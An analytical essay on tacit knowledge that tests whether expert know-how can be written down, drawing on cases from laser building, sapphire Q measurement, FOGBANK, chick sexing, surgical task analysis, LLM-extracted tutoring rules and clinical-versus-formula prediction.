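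If the readers do as well as the comparison group, the manual contains everything such readers need. If only the comparison group succeeds, the manual is incomplete. The cheesemaker could then look at where the readers went wrong and add to the manual, and the owner could try again with new readers. Only repeated failures, after real efforts to repair the manual, would suggest that some of the cheesemaker's knowledge can't be written down. If both groups fail, the work may need more practice than anyone allowed for, or her success may depend on something in the dairy that she doesn't know about.

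The best-known evidence comes from scientists and engineers who were trying to get something to work, and no researcher controlled what they read or whom they phoned.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, a new kind of laser that used carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Physicists wanted to raise the gas pressure to get more power, but an electrical discharge in dense gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser avoided this by using electrical pulses too short for an arc to form, and it kept the voltage manageable by sending them across the laser's axis instead of along it.

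A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device in early 1970, about two years after first getting one to work. Building it did not take a large organisation. The equipment cost between about £500 and £2,000, and most of it was already standard in laser laboratories. Somebody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. This method could easily miss a laboratory that had built a laser from the journals alone, which is the case that would matter most. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications for research grants, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. None of these searches found a laboratory he had missed.

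A considerable literature on the laser existed by the time Collins published. Even so, nobody he had spoken to had built a working one from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. But Collins twice heard of people failing to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser himself.

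Two of his examples show what the documents lacked. One concerns inductance, the tendency of an electrical component to oppose changes in current. Another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which physicists at the time thought insignificant. Nobody could have put this in an article until someone noticed it, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that only his previous experience had enabled him to do so.

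The other example concerns the electrodes of a more advanced version of the laser. The laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for the electrodes' curved shape and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. The recipients already had the equations, but they also needed a sentence telling them that the shape could be approximate. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

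### What the laser failures show

Collins had no doubt that the early articles were written mainly to claim priority, not to tell readers how to build the laser. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article contains enough to show that you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". When readers fail with instructions like these, we learn very little about whether better instructions would have worked.

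Competition also affected what physicists told one another in person. They let visitors look round and answered questions truthfully, but often volunteered nothing. A visitor who didn't know what to ask could go home without the most important detail. So some of what laboratories learned through personal contact could have been written down, but the people who knew it preferred to control it. This makes it hard to use the advantage of visiting to measure how much knowledge couldn't be written down.

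Physicists who had visited an open and helpful laboratory often failed too, and had to go back or telephone, so secrecy doesn't explain all the failures. The hosts did not fully understand their own lasers. One researcher had four conflicting theories of how his worked. Another respondent said that big lasers might work one day in five, unpredictably. If the experts' own lasers were this unreliable, a reader's failed attempt is fairly weak evidence that the reader lacked knowledge the experts had.

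The closest thing to a proper test came later, and Collins mentions it only in a footnote. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from an unusually detailed article, which included scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. Its members first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right, and the call led them to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Calling was sensible, but it meant they were no longer working from the article alone. They may have learned something the article lacked, or only been reassured about what it already contained.

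Collins accepted that somebody might build the laser from print, or even reinvent it without reading anything, and he pointed out that a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. But he held that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle". He argued for this on philosophical grounds and offered the laser as an illustration. The laser does not illustrate that claim very well, because a short sentence could convey either the point about inductance or the point about the electrodes. It is a much better example of how little a published article may contain of what its authors know, and how hard it is for them to tell what readers will need.

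### The crystal that rang for an hour

Collins returned to the problem with an experiment that had defeated Western physicists for much longer. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If it vibrates f times a second, and the vibrations take τ seconds to shrink to about 37 per cent of their original size, then:

Q = π × f × τ

The sapphire crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibrations take about 53 minutes to shrink this far if the Q is 4 × 10⁸, but less than seven minutes if it is 5 × 10⁷. Physicists wanted materials with a high Q for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors, because the mirrors' own vibrations can drown out the signal.

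For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported Qs in sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) recounts that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999.

To measure the Q of sapphire, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of it in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the cylinder vibrating with an electric field, and switches the field off. A laser then tracks how quickly the vibrations fade, with slower fading meaning a higher Q. Energy can also leak away through the thread, the clamp that holds it, friction between thread and crystal, and any remaining air, so nearly every mistake makes the Q look too low. Someone with poor technique can get the same low number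 repeatedly and conclude that it is the true value.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow scientist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week's work the group measured a Q above 10⁸ for the first time in the West. One of the Glasgow scientists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

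### Five ways not to have been told

Collins defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but which "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or words. This definition does not distinguish knowledge that cannot be recorded from knowledge that has not been. His five kinds of tacit knowledge are more useful because they separate the reasons a reader might not have been told something. He sorted the details of the sapphire experiment into these kinds roughly as follows, with several falling under more than one.

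| Kind | Why a reader lacks it | Details from the sapphire experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The experts keep it back, or the journal has no room for it | How good a vacuum to use in trial runs; how long to make the thread |
| Mismatched salience | Many things might matter, and the experts don't realise what the newcomer needs to hear, while the newcomer doesn't know what to ask | The vacuum and the length of the thread; also the choice of thread, the clamping and the greasing |
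| Ostensive knowledge | People can convey it by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel, but not by words, diagrams or photographs | How carefully to adjust the clamp; how far to polish a tungsten wire; how much grease to apply |
| Unrecognized knowledge | The experts do something without realising that it matters, and visitors pick up the habit without noticing | Aspects of the thread, the clamping and the greasing |
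| Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge | People do something without knowing how, as when they speak their native language grammatically, and others learn it only by apprenticeship | None |

The choice of vacuum went unrecorded but would have been easy to record. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov halved the time by accepting a poorer vacuum in trial runs and keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also used very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. Nobody would think to mention the vacuum used in a trial run in a published report, but both techniques can be explained in a line or two, and they allowed him to fit in many more attempts.

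Collins left open whether uncognizable knowledge exists, because "reductionists" expect science to explain every human ability eventually, but he found that none had passed between Moscow and Glasgow. He noted that unrecognized knowledge often becomes recognized as a science develops. The case that some knowledge in the sapphire experiment cannot be recorded therefore rests mainly on ostensive knowledge, especially about the grease.

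### Pork fat, in print

Grease between thread and crystal prevents friction, and the amount turned out to be critical. Checkhov showed the Glasgow group two ways of applying it. One was to rub lard into a thick silk thread, wipe most of it off, and hang the crystal in the thread so that it left a thin track of grease. The crystal was then hung again in a finer thread that sat in the track. The other was to run the fine thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. The group learned by trial and error that only some people had suitable skin, and they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

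Two of the details that Checkhov demonstrated in Glasgow, the grease and the short thread, had been in print for more than a decade. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues wrote that a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal is important, and gave pork fat as an example. A diagram in the same book shows a crystal on a very short thread, though Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic.

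This rules out the claim that a visitor had to bring the fact about pork fat from Moscow, but it doesn't settle how much grease to use. In a summary of the paper for his university's website, Collins called the exact method "too subtle to describe". One of the Glasgow experimenters, whom Collins calls Ericson, could look at the band of grease on a crystal and tell that there was slightly too little. He could also explain that the crystal wobbled with too much grease and that the thread stuck and slipped with too little.

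Ericson's judgement may well be hard to put into words, but "a little less than that" is a quantity. Somebody could weigh the thread before and after greasing it, or photograph good and bad bands under the same light. Collins does not describe anyone trying either. Until somebody tries and fails, we can conclude only that people lacked words for the right amount of grease, not that they couldn't have recorded it. Collins's account of the two methods already gives a newcomer a fairly good start.

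Differences between crystals also make it harder to tell how much tacit knowledge mattered. After his first visit, Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire in Glasgow. The group spent three weeks on it, tried 20 arrangements of thread and clamp, and never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. Their failure with it is therefore no evidence that they lacked tacit knowledge, since perfect technique might have failed too. Better crystals can't explain all of the later success, because the group also got a similar result with a sample grown in America. But nobody compared the group's results on the same good crystal with and without Checkhov.

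### A replication from Australia

In July 1999, within weeks of the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian results, using tungsten wire instead of silk. Collins mentions this in a single sentence and doesn't explain how the group did it. If the replication really was independent, personal contact with the Moscow group was not necessary, which is a serious problem for the view that only an apprentice of the Russians could have learned to make the measurement.

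It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that the published documents were inadequate. The Australians may have worked out what the documents left out. Collins allowed for this when he wrote that people can repeat a difficult measurement by reinventing the method. A reader who has to rediscover the method has not learned it from the document, even if the document persuaded her that it was worth looking for.

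Persuasion seems to have been a large part of what Glasgow gained from Moscow as well. Some Western universities had indicated that they did not trust the Russian results. The Glasgow scientists came to trust them after a few days in Moscow, although they had not seen a high Q measured there. The Russians' care impressed them, and they kept believing the results through months of failure. The group's leader said that what they learned "most of all was patience". Before, they might have accepted a Q that came out the same several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would continue for days, making tiny changes, before he believed such a result.

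People can write down that a measurement takes days of small adjustments, and Collins suggested that scientists report how many attempts their results had needed. A sceptical reader might not believe these reports, or might give up anyway. In that case she would lack confidence in what she had read, and watching someone work is a good way to gain it. Part of the advantage of a visit would then come from trust rather than from knowledge that the documents couldn't convey.

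### The impurity in FOGBANK

When experts retire, their successors may have to work mostly from documents. FOGBANK is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. Production had ended by the early 1990s, and the government later needed more of it to refurbish old warheads. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

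In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late, and the agency spent $69 million dealing with the problems. GAO put much of the blame on management, though people often blame the retirement of experts. The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency used a pilot plant less than it had planned and put off work on a substitute. Only $22 million of the $69 million went to solving the production problems. The rest paid for developing the substitute and keeping another plant ready during the delay.

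A 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal gave the technical explanation. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new material came out purer than the old and did not work as intended, because it needed some of the original impurity. The staff then changed the process to make the product as impure as before.

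It seems nobody had ever known this. The original workers made good material, but they had not documented the impurity's role or deliberately controlled it. If the agency had brought them all back from retirement, they could have described what they used to do and perhaps recognised a bad batch, but they could not have told anyone that the new material was too clean.

So the impurity is a poor example of lost expert knowledge, unless knowledge includes everything that happens to make a process work. Once the staff understood what the impurity did, they could specify it in writing, and their successors can now know something the original makers did not.

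The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints answers in which the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. The agency had an obvious interest in denying this after GAO's criticism. But its denial and GAO's account may both be partly right, since a recipe can survive and still omit something that its authors never knew.

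The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge that designers pass on by working together. They suggested that if nobody did this work for long enough, the knowledge would die out and the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented", so anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them. FOGBANK fits their view that an organisation can't simply resume work from its old documents. It doesn't support the stronger view that documents could never be enough, because the workers didn't know the missing information either.

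### Novices with the internet

None of these cases had a control group, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of people learning laboratory work without a teacher. Their paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would help. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time.

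The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. They received goals but no protocols, and their only laboratory training was in safety. They could watch videos and read discussion forums but could not post questions. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

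Five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 who also had the models (5.2 per cent). A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Far more people succeeded at one of those tasks, growing cells: 55.3 per cent with the internet alone and 68.8 per cent with the models. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

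The low completion rates are weak evidence that the rest of the work depends on unwritten expertise, because the participants were novices and the documents-only test calls for competent readers. They also had to find their own instructions, so some may have failed because they never found a good document. Access to a model did not guarantee good instructions either, since Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Most importantly, the study had no third group with an experienced teacher. If only 10 per cent of that group had finished in eight weeks, the main obstacle would have been the difficulty of the work.

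The results for growing cells are more informative because a success is easier to interpret than a failure. Learners usually have someone experienced to show them how to do this practical work, but more than half of the people who had only the internet succeeded without in-person help. Some of them may have learned from videos, which also count as documents.

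## How much can experts put into words?

If a physicist can't say how much grease a thread needs, the amount may be impossible to put into words, or he may never have tried to measure it. Most claims about tacit knowledge are open to the same doubt. Once people agree that a skill is tacit, they have little reason to look for an explanation, and a beginner who asks for one seems to have missed the point. Calling a skill tacit can also suit experts, because they avoid giving an explanation that others could criticize.

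Someone who is sceptical about tacitness calls knowledge tacit only as a last resort. He accepts that the cheesemaker knows something unwritten, which the sceptic at the dairy denies. But he thinks that "I can't explain it" usually means "I haven't worked out how to explain it", and that experts forget what it was like to lack the skill. For example, a parent may run behind a wobbling bicycle for an hour without mentioning that it balances more easily at speed.

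Some snowboarding instructors explain much better than others, and a beginner benefits from hearing that she should keep her weight on her front foot and turn her body first, so that the board follows. But the same words would probably help her much less if the instructor never demonstrated the turn. This suggests that words have limits, though a film can also show a turn. What instructors put into words is also a poor guide to how much they could, because they are paid to teach people to snowboard and will naturally demonstrate whatever is quicker to show than to describe.

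The essay *limits to legibility* gives a more general reason to expect explanations to fall short. Its example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, which anyone can follow as a series of board positions. It also has a neural network that rates how promising a position is, and each rating depends on a huge number of earlier games. The essay compares these ratings to human intuition, which gives a person a feeling but not the experiences behind it.

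This plausibly explains why an expert can't say where her feeling came from. But a learner only needs to know what the feeling responds to, and someone other than the expert might be able to find that out.

### Fifty-five million chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, to avoid feeding birds that will never lay. Professional sexers open the chick's vent with their fingers and look for a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. They can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases they say they have no idea how they decide. Philosophers use the job in a thought experiment about a sexer who unknowingly relies on smell, but real sexers rely on sight.

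The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to tell male chicks from female ones in a published set of 18 photographs. He and a colleague eventually asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, for help. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how they watched and interviewed him while he sexed several hundred birds, then had him circle the important area in each photograph. By comparing the circled areas, the two researchers, who could not do Carlson's job, worked out that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched this difference for Carlson, and he agreed that it told the sexes apart.

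They explained on a single page how to find the bead, and gave the rule that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. People with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 photographs, spent about a minute reading the page, and sorted the photographs again in a different order. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' full-time experience sorted the same photographs.

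| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Expected score if each type appeared as often as it does in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before reading the page | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the page | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice with the photographs doesn't explain the improvement, because a second group of novices, who took the test twice without reading the page, did slightly worse the second time. Before reading the page, the novices and the professionals found rather different photographs difficult (the correlation was 0.21), but afterwards they mostly missed the same ones (0.82). This change is better evidence than the scores that the professionals also go by the shape of the bead, since they would probably have missed different photographs if they went by something else.

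The test is not enough to show that a minute's reading makes somebody better than a professional. Biederman and Shiffrar found their rule by studying the same 18 photographs that they used in the test, so the rule may fit those pictures better than it would fit new ones. The photographs also came from a poultry researcher who had published them to illustrate rare and difficult types. In at least one of them, a hollow bead looked as if it bulged, and all five professionals got that one wrong.

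A photograph also leaves out most of the job. With a live chick, the sexer can vary the pressure of her fingers and watch the bead swell and shrink, which probably makes its shape easier to see. She has to open the vent without injuring the bird and decide its sex almost at once. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could have matched the professionals in a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. Someone who was right 90 per cent of the time would have owed the hatchery $2.60 for every 100 chicks.

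Still, the experiment shows that people can work for decades at a task that seems impossible to explain, even though much of the visual judgement can be described on one page. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their answers.

Biederman and Shiffrar also suggested why this rule was so easy to pass on. People can readily see whether an edge bulges or is hollow from almost any angle, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging exactly how curved it is. Their other example is telling tanks apart, where only the Warsaw Pact tanks in their drawings have turrets with completely rounded rears. A skill that depends on fine differences of degree, as judging the firmness of curd may, should be harder to pass on.

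### Asking for reasons

Carlson could point to the right place, but other experts might confidently point to the wrong one. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all said no when asked whether it could have mattered.

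Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what causes their judgements. When they explain a judgement, they give whatever reason seems plausible, which is often the one a bystander would guess. Victor's theory that nearly all faults in bottling machines begin with heat could be such an explanation. He may find the right part by some other means and then explain his success in the way that makes most sense to him.

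The main criticism came from Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people report inaccurately when researchers ask about something they never attended to, because they have to infer the answer instead of remembering it. The shoppers were presumably attending to the fabric, not the order of the stockings. Ericsson and Simon thought people can report what they were attending to much more accurately, especially during the task or soon afterwards.

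This suggests asking experts what they do rather than asking them for explanations. It still gives no reason to trust the shoppers' explanations, or an expert's account of why she is good at her job. If the cheesemaker says that evening milk sets slowly because the cows are tired, she is probably guessing. If she says that she presses the curd near the wall of the vat before she cuts it, she is more likely to be right, and someone can watch her to check.

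### How to interview a surgeon

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out which decisions and cues lie behind skilled work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, divide methods of this sort into two stages: getting the knowledge out of the expert, and putting it into a form that others can use. In more detail, an analyst usually works roughly as follows:

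1. She reads about the task and watches people do it, so that she knows the vocabulary and can ask sensible questions.
2. She decides what sort of description she needs, such as a list of steps or a tree of decisions.
3. She asks an expert to describe the task from beginning to end, then goes back over each step. What tells you to start? What are you looking at or feeling for? What else could you do here, and how do you choose?
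4. She writes the answers up as actions and "if–then" decisions, and the expert corrects the draft. She repeats this with other experts separately and combines their accounts.
5. She turns the result into training material or a checklist.

The third step, asking further questions, draws out most of the detail. Asked to describe her job, the cheesemaker might say, "Then I cut the curd when it's ready." Further questions could turn this into a decision: if the curd splits cleanly over a finger and the whey in the split is clear, she cuts it; if the split is ragged, she waits five minutes and tries again.

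Researchers on this question have often studied surgeons because surgeons teach operations partly by describing them. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then used cognitive task analysis to interview those three surgeons and three others. From the interviews they drew up a master list of 46 steps: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions.

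To score omissions, the researchers used the transcript of each lesson to mark which steps on the list the surgeon had mentioned. On average, the surgeons left out 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action, not just what to do, only 13 per cent of the time. The interviews helped, but the surgeons still gave only 44 per cent of all the steps when they described the operation without prompting, and 66 per cent after follow-up questions.

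Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) had found something similar with an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four trauma surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five described it with visual aids and instruments to hand. Surgeons without an analyst's help left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. A tenth surgeon, interviewed using cognitive task analysis, gave a much fuller account. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, some of the difference may have come from the surgeon rather than the method.

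The usual explanation is that practice makes steps automatic. A surgeon who no longer has to think about which way to turn the blade leaves that detail out when describing the operation. This fits Ericsson and Simon's account, since people can't simply remember what they didn't attend to.

The cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions, so "73 per cent" means that the average surgeon left out between three and four of them. Scoring against a combined list also penalises a surgeon for leaving out steps that only her colleagues consider necessary, or that she thinks her students already know. The scoring doesn't measure how much worse the students would have operated without the missing steps.

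These studies also have a more basic limit as evidence about tacit knowledge. A step got onto the list only because some surgeon eventually put it into words, so every omission in the results is of knowledge that could be recorded. If the surgeons also knew something that none of them could express, it would not be on the list, and leaving it out would not affect anyone's score. Omission studies are strong evidence that an expert's first description is badly incomplete, but they can't show that a complete description is impossible.

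### Rules from watching tutors

An interviewer can miss what an expert doesn't notice, so another approach is to study what experts do. Cho and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring, using a large language model to look for the pattern in what expert teachers did. Their material was 700 excerpts that Wang and colleagues (2024) had collected from real online lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert teachers had added the replies they would have given.

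In one excerpt, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says ten are left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these excerpts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to work out the steps in the experts' thinking. It listed eight, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking questions that guide the child towards the mistake, and getting the child to try again. For comparison, they used a set of rules that Wang and colleagues had drawn up through cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors. The rules had three steps, each with a list of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy.

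The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Each read one set of rules, or none, and saw three examples of expert replies, then wrote replies to five children's mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. A model scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The researchers averaged the two scores and compared the result with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

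| Guidance for the novices | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Rules the model wrote without seeing any lessons | 0.482 |
| Rules the model wrote from the lessons, limited to three steps | 0.463 |
| Rules from interviews with expert tutors | 0.429 |
| Rules the model wrote from the lessons, with no limit on steps | −0.088 |

The minus sign means that novices with the last set of rules scored slightly higher than the experts. The margin of error runs from 0.784 points ahead to 0.607 behind, so the result doesn't establish that the novices were as good as the experts. But they scored 0.517 points higher than novices with the experts' own rules, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. In a separate study, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself and also scored higher with the rules from the lessons, by 0.246 points, than with the experts' rules.

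Cho and colleagues think this confirms Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. On their interpretation, the tutors' replies contained knowledge that the tutors could not put into words, and the model put it into words for them. If so, that knowledge had not been recorded but could be, and the result would support sceptics about tacit knowledge at least as much as it supports Polanyi.

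The details make even that interpretation doubtful. About four-fifths of the advantage that the model's rules had over the experts' rules came from caring, where the gap was smaller by 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's rules told novices to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of their replies opened with something like "Good try". The experts' rules also included "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student", but as items on two long menus, where a novice with five replies to write could easily overlook them. So the experiment may have compared clear instructions with awkward ones, rather than knowledge that can be observed with knowledge that can be stated.

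It also doesn't take much expertise to know that children should be encouraged. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from two university websites about correcting students did about as well overall as the rules from the lessons. The lesson-based rules did score higher for usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, so the model may have learned something about teaching arithmetic that the general tips lack. This is probably the paper's best evidence for unwritten expertise. But a model wrote those replies, and the experiment with human novices did not test the general tips.

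The scoring is another weakness. GPT-4o did most of it, although the main results held when another company's model scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies. Their ranking agreed fairly well with the model's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54), the more important quality if the aim is to teach arithmetic. No child read the novices' replies, so nobody knows whether children would have corrected their mistakes after reading them.

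The rules from interviews are also a fairly weak standard of comparison. They came from only four tutors, and novices who used them did no better than novices who used rules the model had written without seeing any lessons. In one of the paper's simpler analyses, the difference between novices with the experts' rules and novices with no guidance was not statistically significant. Cho and colleagues have good evidence that these rules were not the best guidance a novice could get, but much weaker evidence that the tutors could not have written better ones, since nobody showed the tutors the model's list and asked whether they would have added anything.

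### What was left over

None of the studies measured everything the experts knew, so no single percentage can express how much of their knowledge was merely unrecorded. The study of surgeons came closest to such a measure. When the surgeons first described the cricothyrotomy in interviews, they left out 56 per cent of the steps. Follow-up questions brought out about two-fifths of the missing steps, and their colleagues' interviews could supply the rest. Everything the researchers counted as missing could therefore be recorded, though no single surgeon supplied all of it.

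With the chicks, the page gave novices most of what they needed to judge the photographs. It didn't teach them to handle a live bird, which takes practice however good the instructions are, as cutting curd does. In the tutoring experiment, the novices with the best rules roughly matched the experts' scores, so it isn't clear that the rules left anything out. But a written reply to one mistake is a small part of tutoring, and the experts may have been better at parts the researchers didn't score, such as deciding what to do when the child gets it wrong again.

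Rare cases are the hardest part of chick sexing to write down. The professionals estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, but between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4 per cent. They spent much of the extra time learning unusual types of chick, and one had heard that there were more than 1,000 types of each sex. The simple rule doesn't always work for the unusual types, so a sexer may have to recognise each one individually.

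Biederman and Shiffrar thought that photographs, and not only experience, could teach this part of the skill. Sexers may take years to learn the rare types simply because they have to wait for them to hatch, whereas an album of photographs would let a trainee compare dozens in an afternoon. None of the professionals they interviewed had ever seen such an album.

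## When is experienced judgement no better than a guess?

A bad chick sexer soon learns that she is bad at the job, but many people work for decades without such feedback. They may be as confident as a good sexer, and as unable to say how they decide, yet have no skill. The cheesemaker's admirer would be wrong to credit such people with unwritten knowledge merely because they are experienced and confident.

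### Secretaries and the drawing test

In the 1950s, psychologists often looked for brain damage with the Bender-Gestalt test, in which a patient copies simple geometric designs. For *The Effectiveness of Clinicians' Judgments* (1959), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg collected drawings by 30 patients, half of whom had brain damage. He asked psychologists, trainees and secretaries to say which patients had it.

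| Judges | Number of judges | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Staff psychologists | 4 | 65% |
| Psychology trainees | 10 | 70% |
| Secretaries | 8 | 67% |

Tossing a coin would get about half the drawings right, so all three groups did better than chance. But the psychologists did no better than people with no training. Some drawings presumably looked odd to anybody, and the psychologists' years of practice seem to have added nothing to that impression.

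The study tested only four staff psychologists, so it can't rule out that a few clinicians were much better. Goldberg also gave the task to Max Hutt, a leading authority on the test, who got 83 per cent right. Someone with a secretary's accuracy would do that well about once in 30 attempts, so Hutt may have had real skill. The study is still evidence that not everyone who uses the test has his ability.

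Leli and Filskov, in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, had clinicians work from intelligence test results instead of drawings. Half of the 24 people tested had brain damage. Experienced clinicians classified 58 per cent correctly and interns 63 per cent, a difference of about one person. A formula using two measures from the same test classified 83 per cent correctly. When the clinicians also saw the formula's results, the experienced ones improved to 75 per cent and the interns to 68 per cent, but both groups were still less accurate than the formula alone.

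### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists had been arguing about such formulas since Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A typical formula has the form:

prediction = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the person, such as a test score. A statistician chooses the weights (the b's) that best fit past cases, then applies the formula to new ones. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such predictions with those of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. The predicted outcomes ranged from success at college to violence. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

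William Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in eight, and the two differed little in the other 65. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate. This pattern was the same however much experience the clinicians had.

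Experienced judgement can fail partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970, Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula with 11 weights, one for each scale of the test, to predict the clinician's judgements rather than the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. A clinician may judge the same profile differently on different days, and the formula removes that inconsistency.

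If the clinicians had been responding to a subtle pattern that 11 weights couldn't express, the formulas should have done worse. Apparently a one-line formula could capture most of what was useful in each clinician's judgement, even if the clinician could not have stated the weights. This is another case of knowledge that is unrecorded but recordable, and there was less of it than the clinicians probably supposed.

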